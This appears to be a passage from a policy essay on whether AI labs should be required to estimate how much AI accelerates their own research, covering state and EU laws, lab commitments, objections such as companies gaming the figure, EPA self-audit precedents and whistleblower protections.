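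Under the Illinois law, the auditor must have technical expertise and no financial interest in the lab, and the lab can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor must see everything reasonably necessary, including the unredacted versions of published documents. But the audit covers whether the lab complied with the law, not how fast its research is going. An auditor might check whether a lab had made an estimate that its own framework called for, but would have no reason to ask for one otherwise. The audits also don't start until January 2028, more than a year after Anthropic said it had reached its speedup threshold.

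The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise during development. But its preamble exempts models that a company uses for purely internal processes, provided they aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. Toner and colleagues add that the law may not cover internal use outside the EU. This gap is serious because researchers often use new models before their company releases them. The code of practice lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities that may create systemic risk. Signatories therefore have to consider this ability, but they can do so by testing a model on research tasks.

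### What labs have promised

Anthropic's policy is unusual because it sets a threshold for the pace of AI progress. Chan and colleagues quote an earlier version, which referred to compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year." To apply such a threshold, Anthropic has to estimate its speedup at least roughly. Google DeepMind's framework recommends high security for models that could significantly accelerate AI development. Google DeepMind, like OpenAI, could apply its threshold just by testing models.

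In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* for AI companies to let outside evaluators work inside them, and he committed Anthropic to doing so. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same, according to the news agency ANI. METR had already started work inside Anthropic, and its November assessment shows that such access can produce a firm-wide estimate of acceleration. But METR's evaluators were there to study acceleration. If a lab invites evaluators to test only whether its models are dangerous, they may never collect the data for such an estimate.

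On September 29 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). None of these commits the companies to measuring research speedup, and no court can enforce the accord. A board committee could still be useful, because its members could ask for an estimate and the minutes would show whether they got one.

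### Objections to a duty to measure

One objection is that companies would game the figure, as has happened with tests for lead in drinking water. Some American utilities told residents to run their taps before the sampling period, which can flush lead out of the pipes and lower the reading. In 2016 the Environmental Protection Agency advised them not to. An AI lab could game its figure even more easily because it would also help define what it was measuring. Chan and colleagues expect the measures to be hard for outsiders to verify.

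One proposal is for outside organizations to run the staff surveys using a standard method and check the companies' results. Requiring several measures at once also helps. A lab could lower its capital share by moving some computing costs out of its research budget, but its records of computer use would then no longer match its accounts.

Critics can also say that a single number would look more precise than it is. When METR analyzed Anthropic's test scores in different reasonable ways, the results ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. If a law imposed expensive safeguards at 2, a lab could avoid them by choosing a defensible method that gave a lower result. A law could instead require the lab to report a range, along with its definition and method, and to use the same method the next year, so that the trend would be informative even if the level was doubtful.

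Lawmakers could also require the estimate without attaching an automatic penalty or safeguard to it. The lab would then have less reason to bias the estimate. But an estimate with no consequences may have no effect, like the Swedish health care reports that people praised but did not use. As a compromise, lawmakers could require a named executive to explain in writing what the lab intends to do about the result.

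The trade-secret objection is strongest for the most informative measures, such as the breakdown of computing power. Toner and colleagues describe a two-tier system in which the government receives the details and the public gets a general account. California and Illinois already have to provide a confidential channel for summaries of internal risk assessments, so a speedup estimate could go through the same one.

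Chan and colleagues also suggest publishing totals for the whole industry, but totals protect companies less when there are only a few. If three labs report their capital share and the government publishes an average of 70 percent, a lab that reported 60 percent can work out that the other two average 75 percent.

The fear that a duty would push discussion off the record has some support from people who have worked in government. At the 2025 workshop, some of them spoke favorably of AI companies' willingness to share information informally. Toner and colleagues warn that a strict legal duty might give a company's lawyers more say over what it shares, so officials could end up with a formal report and fewer frank conversations. The report suggests softer methods where possible, such as informal requests and invited testimony.

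Informal sharing depends on goodwill, and a lab can avoid a question by not raising it. A lab can't run its computers or pay its staff without creating records, whereas researchers can easily stop writing down their opinions about speedup. A duty to measure is therefore likely to work better if it starts from accounts and computer logs and uses surveys as a supplement. The rule should also specify a form with a space for the estimate, so that a missing estimate is visible.

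The Illinois law lets a lab restrict its auditors' note-taking and copying to protect trade secrets or security. The auditors must still describe their method and the information they reviewed, but without notes they may struggle to defend a disputed finding.

### Protecting people who look

Governments can make it safer for companies to look for problems, rather than ordering them to look. Under its pollution policy *Incentives for Self-Policing* (2000), the EPA waives the punitive part of a fine if a company finds a violation through regular audits, reports it within 21 days and corrects it promptly. The EPA can still take back whatever the company saved by breaking the law. The policy covers only violations that companies discover voluntarily, not those found through monitoring that the law already requires.

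Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, compared violations that companies reported under the EPA's self-audit policy with those the EPA found through its usual enforcement. The self-reported violations tended to be minor and were more likely to concern paperwork than emissions. This could mean that companies hid their serious violations, or that companies willing to audit themselves had fewer of them.

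Short and Toffel studied the same program in *Coerced Confessions* (2008) and found that facilities were more likely to report themselves if they had recently faced inspections or other enforcement, and also if they would receive immunity for what they reported. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), they found that companies that reported themselves went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance. However, these companies had chosen to take part and may already have been better managed. The studies suggest that leniency encourages companies to look for violations, but mainly when they think they might be inspected.

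This would need some changes to work for research speedup. A lab has broken no law by speeding up its research, so there is no fine to reduce. The lab fears having to adopt costly safeguards, and the equivalent of leniency would be extra time to adopt them if it promptly reports reaching a threshold. Some states have gone further on pollution and let companies keep their internal audits out of court. A similar rule for speedup would encourage labs to make estimates, but it would also make the estimates easier to hide.

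Employees can also reveal what a company doesn't want to report. California forbids AI developers to retaliate against certain employees who tell their superiors or the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of SB 53. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Illinois has similar protections and lets employees use the attorney general's hotline, while New York's law has no such protections, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

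SB 53 also requires large developers in California to have an anonymous internal channel for such reports and to share them with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with anyone a report accuses. Davis Wright Tremaine wrongly presents this requirement as an Illinois improvement on California's approach. This provision limits plausible deniability most directly, because a director who has received the quarterly reports can't credibly say that nobody passed the warnings on.

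These protections cover only employees whose job includes dealing with the risk of serious safety incidents. Someone in the finance department who notices that computing has replaced much of the research staff would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report violations of the law. Toner and colleagues note that most whistleblower protection is likewise limited to reports of illegal conduct, so employees may keep quiet about conduct that is worrying but legal.

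Whistleblowers are also better at exposing what a company knows than what it has avoided learning, because they can't leak an estimate that doesn't exist. An employee could still report that managers had refused to make one, but SB 53 would protect the employee only if they had reasonable cause to believe that the refusal violated the lab's own framework or that the lab's work posed a catastrophic danger.
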